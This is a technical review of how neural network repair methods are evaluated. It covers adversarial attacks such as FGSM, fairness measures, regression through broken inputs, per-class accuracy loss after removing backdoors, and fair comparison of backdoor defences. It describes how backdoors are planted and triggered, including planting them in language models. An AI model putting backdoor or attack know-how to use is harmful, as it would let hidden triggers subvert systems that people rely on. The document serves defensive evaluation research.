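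### Stored attacks and fresh attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes an adversarial example in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f, x, y))

Here L is the error of network f on image x with label y, and ∇ₓ L measures how the error changes with each pixel. The attack changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in the direction that raises the error. To make the network predict a chosen class, the attacker instead changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the error for that class.

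Sun, Chen and colleagues tested their repair method, SHARPEN, on FGSM attacks with ε = 0.01 and 0.05. They collected the attacks that succeeded, used some for the repair and tested the repaired network on the rest. The attack success rate fell by 95.00% on a VGG13 network and by 99.80% on a ResNet18, with accuracy losses of 0.66% and 0.37%.

The test images were new to the repair method, so this is a fair measure of generalization to other stored attacks. It does not measure robustness, because the attacks were computed for the original network, and a real attacker would compute new ones for the repaired network. If δ(f, x) is the alteration that an attack computes for network f, the two tests are

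Stored attack: does f′(x + δ(f, x)) give the wrong label?

Fresh attack: does f′(x + δ(f′, x)) give the wrong label?

A repaired network can classify stored adversarial images correctly and still fail when the attack is recomputed. Suppose a network takes two pixels with brightness p and q as input, and classifies the image as a stop sign when p + 3q − 1.9 is positive. An image of a stop sign with p = q = 0.50 gives 0.1, so the network classifies it correctly. FGSM with ε = 0.05 darkens both pixels to 0.45, which lowers the sum to −0.1, and the attack succeeds. Suppose a repair then changes the rule to −p + 3q − 0.85. The original image now gives 0.15 and the stored adversarial image gives 0.05, so the network classifies both correctly. But a new attack computed on the repaired network brightens p to 0.55 and darkens q to 0.45. This lowers the sum to −0.05, so the repaired network fails under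 an attack of the same size.

Something similar happens with retraining. Dong and colleagues point out that networks retrained on attack examples often fall to further attacks adapted to them.

Even a new FGSM attack, generated against the repaired network, would be weak evidence. FGSM assumes that the error keeps changing in the same direction over the whole step, which is often untrue in a deep network. A repair can also make the error nearly flat around the original image, so that FGSM steps in a useless direction and misses damaging alterations nearby. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculate the direction after each, and restart from several random points. If a repair stops FGSM but not these attacks, it has mainly made it harder to find a useful direction from the original image.

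Attacks give a lower bound on the share of vulnerable images because they can miss some, and verifiers give an upper bound because they can fail to prove that a safe image is safe. If a strong attack fools the network on 300 of 1,000 images and a verifier proves 450 safe, between 30% and 55% of the images are vulnerable.

The region-wise experiments of Ma and colleagues cover new attacks, since the proof holds for every alteration within the region. The regions are small, however. On CIFAR-10, each repair covered one image, and only some of its 3,072 pixel values could change, by at most 2/255 of the full range. ProRepair succeeded on all 50 images when 20 values could change and on 41 of 50 when 160 could. Average accuracy after repair stayed at about 76%. With a cruder verifier, ProRepair succeeded on none of the 50 images when 160 values could change, so the success rates depend on the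 verifier as well as the repair method.

A proof for one image is also little evidence of how the network behaves on others. NREPAIR made image classifiers provably robust around 95.72% of the chosen images, on average across six networks, again with a separately modified network for each image. Dong and colleagues then tested these modified networks on ordinary test images. The modified versions of the smallest digit classifier kept 98.69% of its original accuracy, but those of the largest kept only 65.52%. NREPAIR does not use a modified network on other images, but an owner who wanted one robust network would have to.

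### Group disparity and individual discrimination

Group disparity is the difference between two groups' chances of a favourable answer. Sun, Sun and colleagues call a network fair if

|P(f(x) = favourable | group 1) − P(f(x) = favourable | group 2)| ≤ ξ

for every pair of groups, where ξ is the largest acceptable difference. Individual discrimination occurs when changing only a person's protected feature, such as gender, changes the answer. An evaluator measures it by making that change for many people and counting how often the decision flips.

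A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans. Eighty of the men and 60 of the women work full time, and exactly those people would repay. Half of each group has a degree, which is unrelated to repayment.

| Whom the network approves | Men approved | Women approved | Group disparity | Decisions that flip with gender | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
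| Everyone who works full time | 80 | 60 | 20 points | 0% | 100% |
| Men with a degree and women without one | 50 | 50 | 0 points | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 0 points | 0% | 70% |

Approving everyone gives a perfect score on both fairness measures, and so does refusing everyone, which is only 30% accurate. A fairness score therefore means little unless readers also compare the network's accuracy with that of the best constant answer, which here is to approve everyone and is 70% accurate.

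The full-time rule makes no mistakes but has a disparity of 20 points. Closing that gap means changing at least 20 of the 200 decisions, all of them correct, so accuracy must fall by at least 10 points. A fairness repair can therefore reduce accuracy because of the fairness measure it targets, even if the repair method works perfectly. The size of the loss depends on the measure. *FairFLRep* (2025), which repairs unfair image classifiers, lists several common measures, including equalized odds, which compares groups only among people with the same true outcome. The full-time rule already satisfies equalized odds because it makes no mistakes, but a rule that approves everyone would satisfy it too.

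### CARE's fairness results

Sun, Sun and colleagues tested CARE on three small networks that predict income, creditworthiness and whether a bank customer will open a deposit. They set ξ to 1 percentage point.

| Prediction and protected feature | Disparity before (points) | Disparity after (points) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 4.31 | 1.19 | 88% | 85% |
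| Income, age | 3.31 | 2.30 | 88% | 86% |
| Income, gender | 1.30 | 0.70 | 88% | 86% |
| Credit, age | 6.59 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Credit, gender | 5.24 | 3.74 | 100% | 100% |
| Bank deposit, age | 5.44 | 0.28 | 92% | 91% |

The CARE paper reports that CARE repaired every network and reduced disparity by 61.9% on average. But three of the six results are still above the paper's own limit of 1 point. All six would meet a limit of 5 points, which the paper describes as more realistic, though the income network already met that limit before the repair.

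The 100% accuracy on credit is also suspicious. Nobody can predict perfectly from 20 facts about each applicant who is a good credit risk, so the accuracy was probably measured on data that the network saw in training. If so, it is weak evidence of how the repair affected accuracy on new applicants.

Their sampling method limits what the disparity figures measure. They drew each feature independently, so gender is unrelated to occupation or working hours in their samples. The full-time rule in the example above would show no disparity under this procedure, because equal shares of the sampled men and women would work full time. In real data these features are related, and *FairFLRep* warns that networks exploit such relationships even when the protected feature is not an input. To learn how a network treats actual groups, evaluators should measure disparity on real records.

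To check whether CARE's choice of neurons matters, they repeated the repairs with neurons chosen in other ways. These are averages over the same six cases:

| Neurons adjusted | Reduction in disparity | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by CARE | 61.9% | 1.5 |
| Chosen by gradient (how strongly each affects the output) | 73.6% | 17.8 |
| Chosen at random | 73.7% | 11.8 |
| All | 67.8% | 20.1 |

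CARE ranks last when the methods are compared on fairness alone, and its only advantage is in accuracy. Some of the alternatives may have given nearly everyone the same prediction. Adjusting all the neurons of the income network eliminated the disparity by race but lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%. A network that predicted a low income for everyone would be about as accurate, because about three quarters of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less.

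The weight α controls the same trade-off within CARE. On the bank network, α = 0.1 reduced the disparity to 0.1 points, while α = 0.9 left it at 3.68 points but raised accuracy above its original level. A single fairness result for such a method depends as much on the choice of α as on the method itself.

### Methods tested on several kinds of defect

Sun, Sun and colleagues also used CARE to remove BadNets backdoors from three image classifiers. The attack success rate fell from over 98% to less than 1%, and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. They assumed the owner does not know the trigger, so they reconstructed one from the network and used it both to repair the network and to measure the attack success rate. They acknowledge that a reconstructed trigger does not look exactly like the real one. The result shows that the networks stopped responding to the reconstructed triggers, but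 the researchers could also have tested the real ones, since they had planted the backdoors themselves.

Across all 12 repairs, CARE's average improvement is 80.8%. This figure combines relative reductions in disparity, attack success and safety violations, which have little in common. A 61.9% reduction in disparity may satisfy a network's owner, but an aircraft network with 61.9% fewer safety violations is still unsafe.

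IDNN, published in 2024, searches for the smallest set of neurons that can be frozen to remove a defect. Its developers tested it on five datasets and three kinds of defect: backdoors, unfairness and weak classes, which are classes that a network recognises poorly. In a later test by Sun, Chen and colleagues, it reduced unfairness by about 68% on average and accuracy by 3.97%. That test measured individual discrimination, so the 68% is not comparable with CARE's 61.9%. Freezing every neuron in a simple layered network would remove unfairness by making the network give the same answer to every input, so the accuracy check matters here too. Similarly, assigning every input to a weak class would trivially repair that class.

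## Finding the damage that average accuracy hides

A repair that fixes as many answers as it breaks leaves clean accuracy unchanged, so the usual accuracy condition cannot detect the damage. Sun, Chen and colleagues still used this condition in April 2026. To find the damage, an evaluator has to compare the original and repaired networks on each input and then on each class.

### Fixed and broken inputs

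Suppose a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and a repair fixes 300 of its errors but breaks 300 of its correct answers:

| | Right after the repair | Wrong after the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the repair | 8,700 | 300 (broken) | 9,000 |
| Wrong before the repair | 300 (fixed) | 700 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is 90% both times, because it depends only on the difference between the two counts:

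Change in accuracy = (fixed inputs − broken inputs) / (all test inputs)

The owner may still be worse off. In an example from You and colleagues, doctors are used to an old diagnostic model. If an update makes new mistakes, the doctors may rely on their past experience of the model and misdiagnose patients. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) draw on industrial experience, mostly at Fujitsu, and report that companies needing high reliability want as few of these new errors as possible. They add that new errors are hard to suppress because data drives the changes to the network.

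Papers divide the number of broken inputs by different totals. The negative flip rate, which You and colleagues report, divides it by all test inputs and is 3.0% in the example. The break rate in *RepTran* divides it by the number of inputs that were right before the repair, which gives 3.3%. *Arachne* (2019), by Sohn and colleagues, defined an earlier break rate over only the correct inputs that the method was given to preserve.

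The tests by You and colleagues include a real case much like the example, on a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and grey images. Editable Training and FSGMix both kept accuracy within half a point of the original network's 65.54%. Editable Training, which retrains a network so that later corrections are easier to make, broke 12.45% of the 10,000 test images, so it must have fixed nearly as many. FSGMix, which fine-tunes on altered training images and uses known failures to decide how to alter them, broke only 0.49%.

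Percentages can also hide a bad trade-off when their denominators differ. In its best case, *RepTran* fixed 95.2% of the 21 targeted errors in the test set and broke 0.9% of the 9,118 correct answers, which means it fixed 20 images and broke about 80. In its most damaging case, on Tiny ImageNet, it fixed about 12 of 13 targeted errors and broke about 490 correct answers. *RepTran* describes the trade-off as reasonable because the break rate never exceeded 5.7%. Its combined score is the harmonic mean of the repair rate and one minus the break rate. The repair that fixed about 12 images and broke about 490 scores 0.93 out of 1.

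The comparison slightly understates *RepTran*'s benefit, since a repair may also fix errors outside the targeted group, which the repair rate doesn't count. An owner might accept the worst case if the 13 errors were dangerous and the 490 new ones harmless, but would need to know the counts behind the 90.8% and 5.7% to decide.

### Early work on side effects

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Surgery*, measured changes on individual inputs in language models. They mostly planted backdoors instead of removing them, but the measurement problem is the same. They give each input a score before and after the change, which for a classifier is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and compute the correlation between the two lists:

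C = Σ(s_i − s̄)(s′_i − s̄′) / √[ Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(s′_i − s̄′)² ]

Here s_i and s′_i are the scores of input i before and after the repair, and s̄ and s̄′ are their averages. This "consistency score" is 1 if the network gets exactly the same inputs right as before. For the example above, it is (8,700 × 700 − 300 × 300) / (9,000 × 1,000), or 0.67.

The original sentiment classifier judged film reviews with 93.59% accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning, which could change all 110 million parameters, left accuracy at 93.26% and gave a consistency score of 0.697. The best selective method changed only 1,000 parameters and reached 93.49% and 0.941. The two methods differ by only 0.23 points in accuracy, but the consistency scores imply that about 2.0% of all reviews went from right to wrong after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 0.4% after the selective method.

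Zhang and colleagues argue that changing fewer parameters causes fewer side effects, but their results only partly support this. When they tuned 100,000 parameters chosen at random, accuracy fell to 65.68% and consistency to 0.143, so the choice of parameters matters as well as the number. Their best method starts by tuning all the parameters, then repeatedly resets those that have changed least.

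The consistency score is hard to compare across networks because it depends on their accuracy. Suppose two repairs each fix 0.5% of inputs and break 0.5%. The score is 0.49 for a network with 99% accuracy and 0.98 for one with 50% accuracy, although the repairs did equal damage. The number of broken inputs is easier to interpret.

In 2023, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues tried to predict which inputs a repair would break, so that developers could decide whether to run it (*An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*). They used Arachne to repair the three most common confusions in each of three image classifiers, producing nine repaired networks. They then trained simple predictors on four properties of the original network's output: how evenly it spread its probability over the classes, how far the top class led the second, how much probability it gave the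 true label, and its error on the input.

Broken inputs tended to be those on which the original network had low confidence. The errors it made with high confidence were the hardest to fix. On average, the predictors ranked a randomly chosen broken input above an unbroken one 93% of the time, and a fixed input above an unfixed one 77% of the time.

These figures come from samples in which half the inputs were broken, but broken inputs are rare in practice. If the best predictor performed equally well on the 9,000 correct answers in the example above, it would flag about 1,600 of them, and only about 280 of those would break. That is still a useful list of inputs to check first. But Ishimoto and colleagues trained and tested the predictors on inputs from the same nine repaired networks, so the results don't show that a predictor would work on a new network or another repair method.

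Their sample sizes also suggest that Arachne broke more inputs than it fixed, which they do not discuss. In each comparison, they balanced the samples by reducing the larger group to the size of the smaller one, which left 402 fixed inputs and 580 broken ones. The fixed and broken inputs were almost certainly the smaller groups, so balancing would not have reduced their numbers. Arachne apparently broke more than it fixed even on the test images it had used for the repairs.

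### Measuring losses by class

Broken inputs do more harm if they are concentrated. A traffic-sign reader that loses 30 images spread over 43 signs has become slightly worse, but one that loses 30 images of stop signs may be dangerous. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, from September 2026, therefore compares the two networks class by class. For class c, the change in accuracy is

R_c = A_c(f′) − A_c(f)

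where A_c is the share of that class's test images that a network classifies correctly. The preservation loss keeps only the declines:

D_c = max(0, −R_c)

The worst-class loss is the largest D_c. The tail loss is the average D_c over the 20% of classes with the largest D_c (two classes out of 10, or 20 out of 100).

Here is a ten-class example with equally common classes:

| | Cat | Dog | Bird | Ship | Frog | Airplane | Car | Deer | Horse | Truck |
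|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (points) | −12 | −6 | −1 | 0 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +4 | +4 |
| Preservation loss (points) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The changes add up to zero, so overall accuracy is unchanged. The worst-class loss is 12 points, and the tail loss is (12 + 6)/2 = 9 points.

The tail needs a more general formula when 20% of the classes is not a whole number:

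Tail loss = min over η of [ η + (1 / (0.2 · C)) · Σ max(0, D_c − η) ]

C is the number of classes, and η separates the tail from the rest. With ten classes and η = 6, the formula gives 6 + (12 − 6)/2 = 9, as before. GTSRB has 43 classes of traffic sign, and 20% of 43 is 8.6, so the eight worst classes count fully and the ninth counts for 0.6 of a class.

The two measures are useful together because one bad class and many bad classes need different responses. Class losses of 30, 0, 0, 0 and 30, 28, 26, 24 have the same worst-class loss. In the first case an owner might collect more examples of the damaged class, but in the second the owner would do better to look for another repair.

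Overall accuracy can hide these losses by diluting them or by offsetting them with gains in other classes, as in the example above. Dilution increases with the number of classes, so losses are easiest to miss on datasets with many classes. If one class loses 30 points and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 3 points with ten equally sized classes, 0.3 with a hundred and 0.03 with a thousand.

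### Losses after backdoor repair

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* tested six repair methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, with backdoors from BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware. Three of the methods were plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and ANP. The other three were NAD, which fine-tunes a copy of the network and trains the original to imitate it; I-BAU, which repeatedly searches for an alteration that fools the network and trains the network to resist it; and D3, which pushes the weights away from their backdoored starting point. The researchers gave each method clean images equal to 5% of the training set and ran each repair three times, with a different sample of clean images each time.

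The researchers selected a version of each repaired network by its attack success rate (ASR), with a limit of 10%, and then by clean accuracy. They looked at individual classes only after this selection, so the networks they examined were ones that an evaluator using the conventional measures would have accepted. Fine-tuning and NAD never met the ASR limit against Input-Aware, which left 48 of the 54 combinations of dataset, attack and method.

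The table shows some of the CIFAR-100 results, in percentage points. Each is an average over the runs that met the limit.

| Attack | Repair method | Change in overall accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss | Loss in the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fine-tuning | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 | 2.00 |
| BadNets | ANP | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 | 52.00 |
| BadNets | D3 | −7.72 | 18.22 | 29.67 | 2.33 |
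| WaNet | Fine-tuning | +1.98 | 3.27 | 9.00 | 2.67 |
| WaNet | ANP | +2.20 | 4.32 | 16.67 | 16.67 |
| Input-Aware | Fine-pruning | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 | 0.00 |
| Input-Aware | I-BAU | −0.69 | 15.88 | 29.50 | 2.50 |
| Input-Aware | D3 | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 | 1.00 |

ANP's repair of the BadNets network cut accuracy on one of the hundred classes by 52 points. It would still pass many evaluations, because the attack success rate was 5.73% and overall accuracy fell by only 1.91 points. D3's overall results against Input-Aware were even better, with an attack success rate of 0.05% and slightly higher accuracy, but its worst class lost 25 points.

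The class that lost 52 points was the backdoor's target class. Pruning could plausibly cause this, because neurons that push triggered images towards the target class may also help the network recognise real members of that class. Deleting them can then weaken both the backdoor and that recognition. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* also cites earlier work by Hsieh and colleagues in which removing a backdoor harmed the target class more than the others.

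Checking only the target class can miss the worst damage, however. In 36 of the 48 combinations, a different class lost the most accuracy in every run. On GTSRB, none of the six methods reduced accuracy on the target class of the WaNet backdoor, but accuracy on other signs fell by 5 to 16 points.

An evaluator also can't reuse one method's list of vulnerable classes for another. The researchers compared the worst-hit 20% of classes for each pair of methods, dividing the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median overlap was 0.22. Two random lists of 20 classes out of 100 would overlap by about 0.11, so the methods' lists overlap more than chance would predict, but not by much. Some of that overlap may be an artefact, because all the methods started from the same network, and a class on which that network happened to score unusually well is likely to decline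 under any repair.

The pattern held when the researchers moved the target of the Input-Aware backdoor to two other CIFAR-100 classes. D3 still left overall accuracy almost unchanged but had tail losses of 11.32 and 12.90 points. The network's architecture made more difference. ANP's tail loss against WaNet was 2.63 points on a VGG19 network and 15.42 on a PreAct-ResNet18, so a class-level result for one architecture may not hold for another.

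### How much of the loss is noise

Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so one image changes the accuracy of its class by one point. Because the worst-class loss is the largest drop in accuracy among the 100 classes, it would be several points by chance even if a repair harmed no class systematically.

The size of this effect can be estimated with a few assumptions. Suppose the repair breaks a share b of all images and fixes the same share, that these rates are the same in every class, and that the images change independently. The expected change in every class is then zero. With n test images per class, the standard deviation of the change, which is its typical size, is

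σ = 100 · √(2b / n) percentage points

The largest loss among 100 classes is then about 2.5σ on average, and the mean of the 20 largest is about 1.4σ. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100.

| Assumption | σ (points) | Expected worst-class loss | Expected tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of images broken, 5% fixed | 3.2 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| 10% of images broken, 10% fixed | 4.5 | 11.2 | 6.3 |
| 25% of images broken, 25% fixed | 7.1 | 17.7 | 9.9 |

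The last row is deliberately extreme. It describes a network with 50% accuracy whose errors after the repair are independent of its errors before, as if someone had replaced it with an unrelated network of the same accuracy. A real repair should change far fewer answers. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* does not report the number of broken images, but 10% is plausible for networks that start with 64% to 70% accuracy, because Editable Training broke 12.45% on a network of similar accuracy.

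Plain fine-tuning provides a rough check. Against WaNet, it raised overall accuracy by 1.98 points while the worst class lost 9.00, so that class did 11.0 points worse than the average class. The predicted gap in the 10% row is 11.2. Against BadNets, the gap was 13.1 points for the worst class and 6.5 for the tail, compared with predictions of 11.2 and 6.3. Fine-tuning may have harmed some classes, but these gaps look close to what noise alone would produce.

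The study's larger losses are too big for chance to explain. Even under the extreme assumption, chance would push the worst-class loss above about 23 points in only one run out of 20. In their worst classes, ANP lost 52 points, I-BAU lost 29.5 against Input-Aware, and D3 lost 25, with each of D3's three runs between 24 and 26. The tail losses of D3 (11.13 points) and I-BAU (15.88) are also above the extreme row, and tail loss is less sensitive to chance because it averages 20 classes.

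ANP's 16.67-point loss against WaNet is smaller than the worst-class loss in the extreme row but still convincing. The loss was in the target class in all three runs. An evaluator can name that class before seeing any results, so they don't need to allow for picking the worst of a hundred classes. Relative to the average class, the target class's accuracy fell by about four times the standard deviation in the 10% row.

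Other examples are weaker than the study suggests. It cites fine-pruning against Input-Aware, where accuracy improved by 5.17 points while the worst class lost 9.67 points. A loss of that size in one class out of a hundred could easily be chance. D3's large losses against BadNets are probably real, but overall accuracy also fell by 7.72 points, so they were hardly hidden.

Smaller losses are easier to detect on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class. For a network with 91% accuracy, chance would produce a worst-class loss of only about 2 points even if the errors before and after repair were unrelated. ANP lost 15.53 points in its worst class against BadNets, while overall accuracy fell by 1.20 points. I-BAU lost 12.40 points in its worst class against Input-Aware, while overall accuracy fell by 1.11 points. Both losses are far above that level. Fine-pruning lost between 1.57 and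 2.20 points in its worst class, depending on the attack, which could be noise.

The appendix to *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* describes the training and repair settings in detail but includes no control for this noise. The researchers also used only one backdoored network for each combination of dataset, architecture, attack and target class. The three runs differ in the clean images and the randomness of the repair, so they cannot show whether another network with the same backdoor would lose accuracy on the same classes.

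An evaluator could run a control with little extra work by fine-tuning a backdoor-free network on the same clean images and measuring how much accuracy its worst-hit class loses. Alternatively, the evaluator could split the test set, use the first half to find the worst-hit class, and measure that class's drop in accuracy on the second half. The measurement on the second half avoids the selection effect, although with CIFAR-100 it uses only 50 images.

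The counts of fixed and broken inputs also help to judge whether a repair damaged a single class. Suppose a class of 100 images loses 12 points because the repair broke 15 images and fixed 3. If each of the 18 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this bad would happen about once in 265 cases. That is good evidence of damage if the evaluator had a reason to look at this class before seeing the results. But if the evaluator searched a hundred classes with 18 changes each, the chance of finding at least one such split by luck is about 31%.

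### Uneven classes and weaker robustness

In *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warned that repaired networks can have very uneven accuracy across classes or become easier to fool with small changes to the input. Their method, INNER, probes the network's internal representations to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour, then adjusts the neurons responsible. They tested it on backdoors, adversarial attacks and wrong predictions, and report that it preserved accuracy, fairness and robustness. Other repair methods also improved when they used INNER to locate the faulty neurons.

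A repair can even out accuracy across classes and still cause preservation loss. Suppose a network classifies 95% of cars and 75% of cats correctly, and a repair changes both figures to 80%. The gap between the classes disappears, but the network loses 15 percentage points on cars. If the repair instead raised cars to 99% and left cats at 75%, the gap would widen without any preservation loss. An owner can use preservation loss to find what the repair damaged, but an owner who must serve all classes equally well also needs the accuracy of each class after the repair.

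An independent study by You et al. compared INNER with 15 other methods for correcting wrong predictions and sorted the methods into statistically distinct tiers. INNER was in the best tier for fairness but in the worst tier for preserving correct predictions. The study's fairness measure compares groups such as people of different races, or colour and grey images, so it doesn't test the claim about classes. Still, an evaluator who relied on fairness and accuracy would not have seen how many correct predictions INNER broke.

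A repair can also make a network less robust without lowering its clean accuracy, which measures how often the network's answers are right but not how close it came to giving different ones. Suppose a network shown a photograph of a cat assigns a probability of 70% to "cat" and 30% to "dog". If a repair changes these to 52% and 48%, the answer is still right, but a much smaller change to the photograph may now be enough to make it wrong.

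You et al. attacked each repaired network to measure its robustness and found that even a single method's effect varied between datasets. Apricot, which adjusts a network's weights by comparing it with versions trained on parts of the data, reduced the success of attacks by 68% on CIFAR-10 but increased it by 7% on photographs of faces. A robustness result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on another.

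Their measure also has a weakness that can make a damaged network look robust:

Attack success = (inputs right before the attack and wrong after it) / (all test inputs)

An attack has fewer correct answers to spoil when a network is less accurate, so a repair that lowers accuracy can also lower the measured attack success. Suppose a network is right on 900 of 1,000 images and the attack fools it on 450 of them. After a repair, it is right on only 600, and the attack fools it on 400 of those. Measured over all 1,000 images, attack success falls from 45% to 40%, even though the attack now spoils 67% of the network's correct answers, up from 50%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of inputs the network classifies correctly before the attack, provided they also report clean accuracy.

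## Comparing repair methods fairly

One repair method can outperform another because it had better data, more information about the defect or more carefully tuned settings. In a fair comparison, every method starts from the same defective network and uses only the data and information that the network's owner would have.

### The source of the clean data

Most backdoor repairs need some clean, labelled images. Evaluators usually fix the number, often at 5% of the training set, but the methods differ in how many they need. CLP, for example, uses only the network's weights, so a comparison at 5% gives plain fine-tuning 2,500 CIFAR-10 images that CLP doesn't use. Testing with several amounts of clean data, including none, would show when each method is the better choice.

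The source of the images also matters. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the amount at 5% and changed only the source. They trained networks on 95% of CIFAR-10's training images, then repaired them with several kinds of clean data. The "reserved" images are the 5% left out of training, the "synthetic" images come from generative models, and the "external" images are ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10's size.

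The table shows clean accuracy after five methods repaired a BadNets backdoor in a PreAct-ResNet18. NPD adds a small layer that filters out the backdoor's signal, and SAU trains the network to resist adversarial examples.

| Method | Reserved images | Synthetic images | External images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | 90.20% | 87.82% | 79.66% |
| ANP | 89.03% | 88.44% | 82.74% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.72% | 86.19% | 76.42% |
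| NPD | 87.85% | 87.30% | 84.33% |
| SAU | 86.79% | 88.50% | 79.87% |

The attack success rate (ASR) was at most 3.23% in all 15 cases, so the methods differ mainly in accuracy, and the most accurate method is different for each image source. SAU ranks last with reserved images and first with synthetic ones. FT-SAM ranks first with reserved images but fourth with external ones. ANP and NPD change the network less than the fine-tuning methods do, and Wei and colleagues think this is why unfamiliar images harm their results less.

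Repairing the network with clean images from its own training data preserved accuracy best, but sometimes left the backdoor in place, for instance when plain fine-tuning was used against the Blended attack. Unfamiliar images move the weights further from their starting point, which can help remove a backdoor but can also damage the network's other behavior.

The external images are the most realistic test for many owners, who lack the original data and must collect images elsewhere. Repairing a network with such images can severely reduce its accuracy on a harder dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM with synthetic images removed a BadNets backdoor but left the network with 15.39% accuracy. Wei and colleagues first altered each synthetic image slightly, until the defective network classified it more confidently as its correct class. This raised accuracy after the repair to 39.62%, still well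 below the 57.81% that Wu and colleagues measured for a normally trained network of that type.

### What the method knows about the defect

Repair methods also differ in what they assume the defender knows about the backdoor. In the experiments above, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class. Other methods require triggered images with their true labels, and some require a clean twin, a copy of the network without the backdoor.

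Each extra piece of knowledge makes a simpler remedy possible. An owner who has triggered images and their true labels can fine-tune the network on them, so a repair method that needs such images should outperform such fine-tuning. An owner who has a clean twin can use it instead of the defective network. Ranking a method that uses a twin against one that uses only clean images is therefore misleading, even if both repair the same network.

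### Settings, stopping points and repeated runs

Most methods have settings, such as a learning rate or the number of neurons to prune. Abad and colleagues found that developers had mostly chosen these settings by experiment, without giving a clear way to choose them for an unfamiliar network. If researchers tune their own method but run its rivals with default settings, some of their method's lead will come from the tuning. For example, suppose two methods are equally good, and chance alone moves the score of any one setting by about 1 point. The best of 20 settings of one method will on average score about 1.9 points higher than a single setting of the other.

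One recommendation is to use default settings for every method or spend the same tuning effort on each. Default settings show what an owner would get by downloading and running the code, but they penalize a method whose developers chose them for a different kind of dataset. Equal tuning removes that handicap, provided that the evaluator tunes on separate validation data and uses only measurements the owner could make. For example, an owner can measure clean accuracy but can't measure attack success rate (ASR) without the trigger.

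The same restriction applies to deciding when to stop a repair. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* selects a version of each repaired network by its true ASR, which an owner without triggered images can't measure. This shows what a method can achieve, but to find out what such an owner would end up with, the evaluator has to stop every method by a rule the owner could follow, such as halting when accuracy on validation images has fallen by 2 points.

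A single run of each method is rarely enough. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. If ASR has a standard deviation of 20 points between runs, the difference between two methods, each averaged over three runs, has a standard error of about 16 points. Ten runs each would reduce that to about 9. Even then, the average can mislead when some runs remove the backdoor and others leave it intact, so it is better to publish the result of every run.

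### Rankings that change with the dataset and architecture

Abad and colleagues also made the largest of these comparisons, completing 2,798 runs. They combined three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), four architectures (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16) and five attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus). They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data, included networks with no backdoor, and used each defence's default settings.

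The table shows six of the defences. Only NAD, I-BAU and AIBD repair a network after training. PDB plants a harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's, and Trap and Replace steers the backdoor into a part of the network that it later replaces. Metasift picks out clean examples from the poisoned data before training. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then ASR, averaged over architectures and attacks at a poisoning rate of 1%. The last two columns give clean accuracy when the network had no backdoor.

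| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100, no backdoor | ImageNet-1K, no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| NAD | 64.5% / 33.2% | 0.1% / 50.0% | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 40.2% / 24.6% | 2.1% / 0.9% | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| AIBD | 2.9% / 0.1% | no result | 3.6% | no result |
| PDB | 64.8% / 36.7% | no result | 71.6% | no result |
| Trap and Replace | 55.2% / 18.1% | 14.6% / 2.9% | 55.3% | 14.7% |
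| Metasift | 12.3% / 22.7% | 70.8% / 0.2% | 12.6% | 70.9% |

The ranking of the methods reverses between the two datasets. NAD is among the best on CIFAR-100 and Metasift among the worst, but on ImageNet-1K only Metasift removes the backdoor and leaves a usable network, while none of the three repair methods produces a usable classifier. I-BAU had an ASR of 0.9% but an accuracy of only 2.1%, so reporting ASR alone would make it look excellent.

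NAD's accuracy on ImageNet-1K was 0.1%, which is what a network would get by giving the same answer to every image, since there are 1,000 classes. Its ASR suggests that this happened. The average ASR was 50.0% at every poisoning rate but one, where it was 42.9%, or three sevenths. Such averages would be expected if each repaired network had an ASR of either 0% or 100%, depending on whether its constant answer was the target class. NAD's average ASR was also 50.0% on networks that had never had a backdoor, so it can't be used to judge backdoor removal on this dataset.

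These results show that an owner can't safely apply the published code to a new dataset without checking accuracy afterwards. NAD and I-BAU might still work on ImageNet-1K with other settings. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably understate how well several defences work, and a learning rate that suits small images may well ruin a network trained on large ones.

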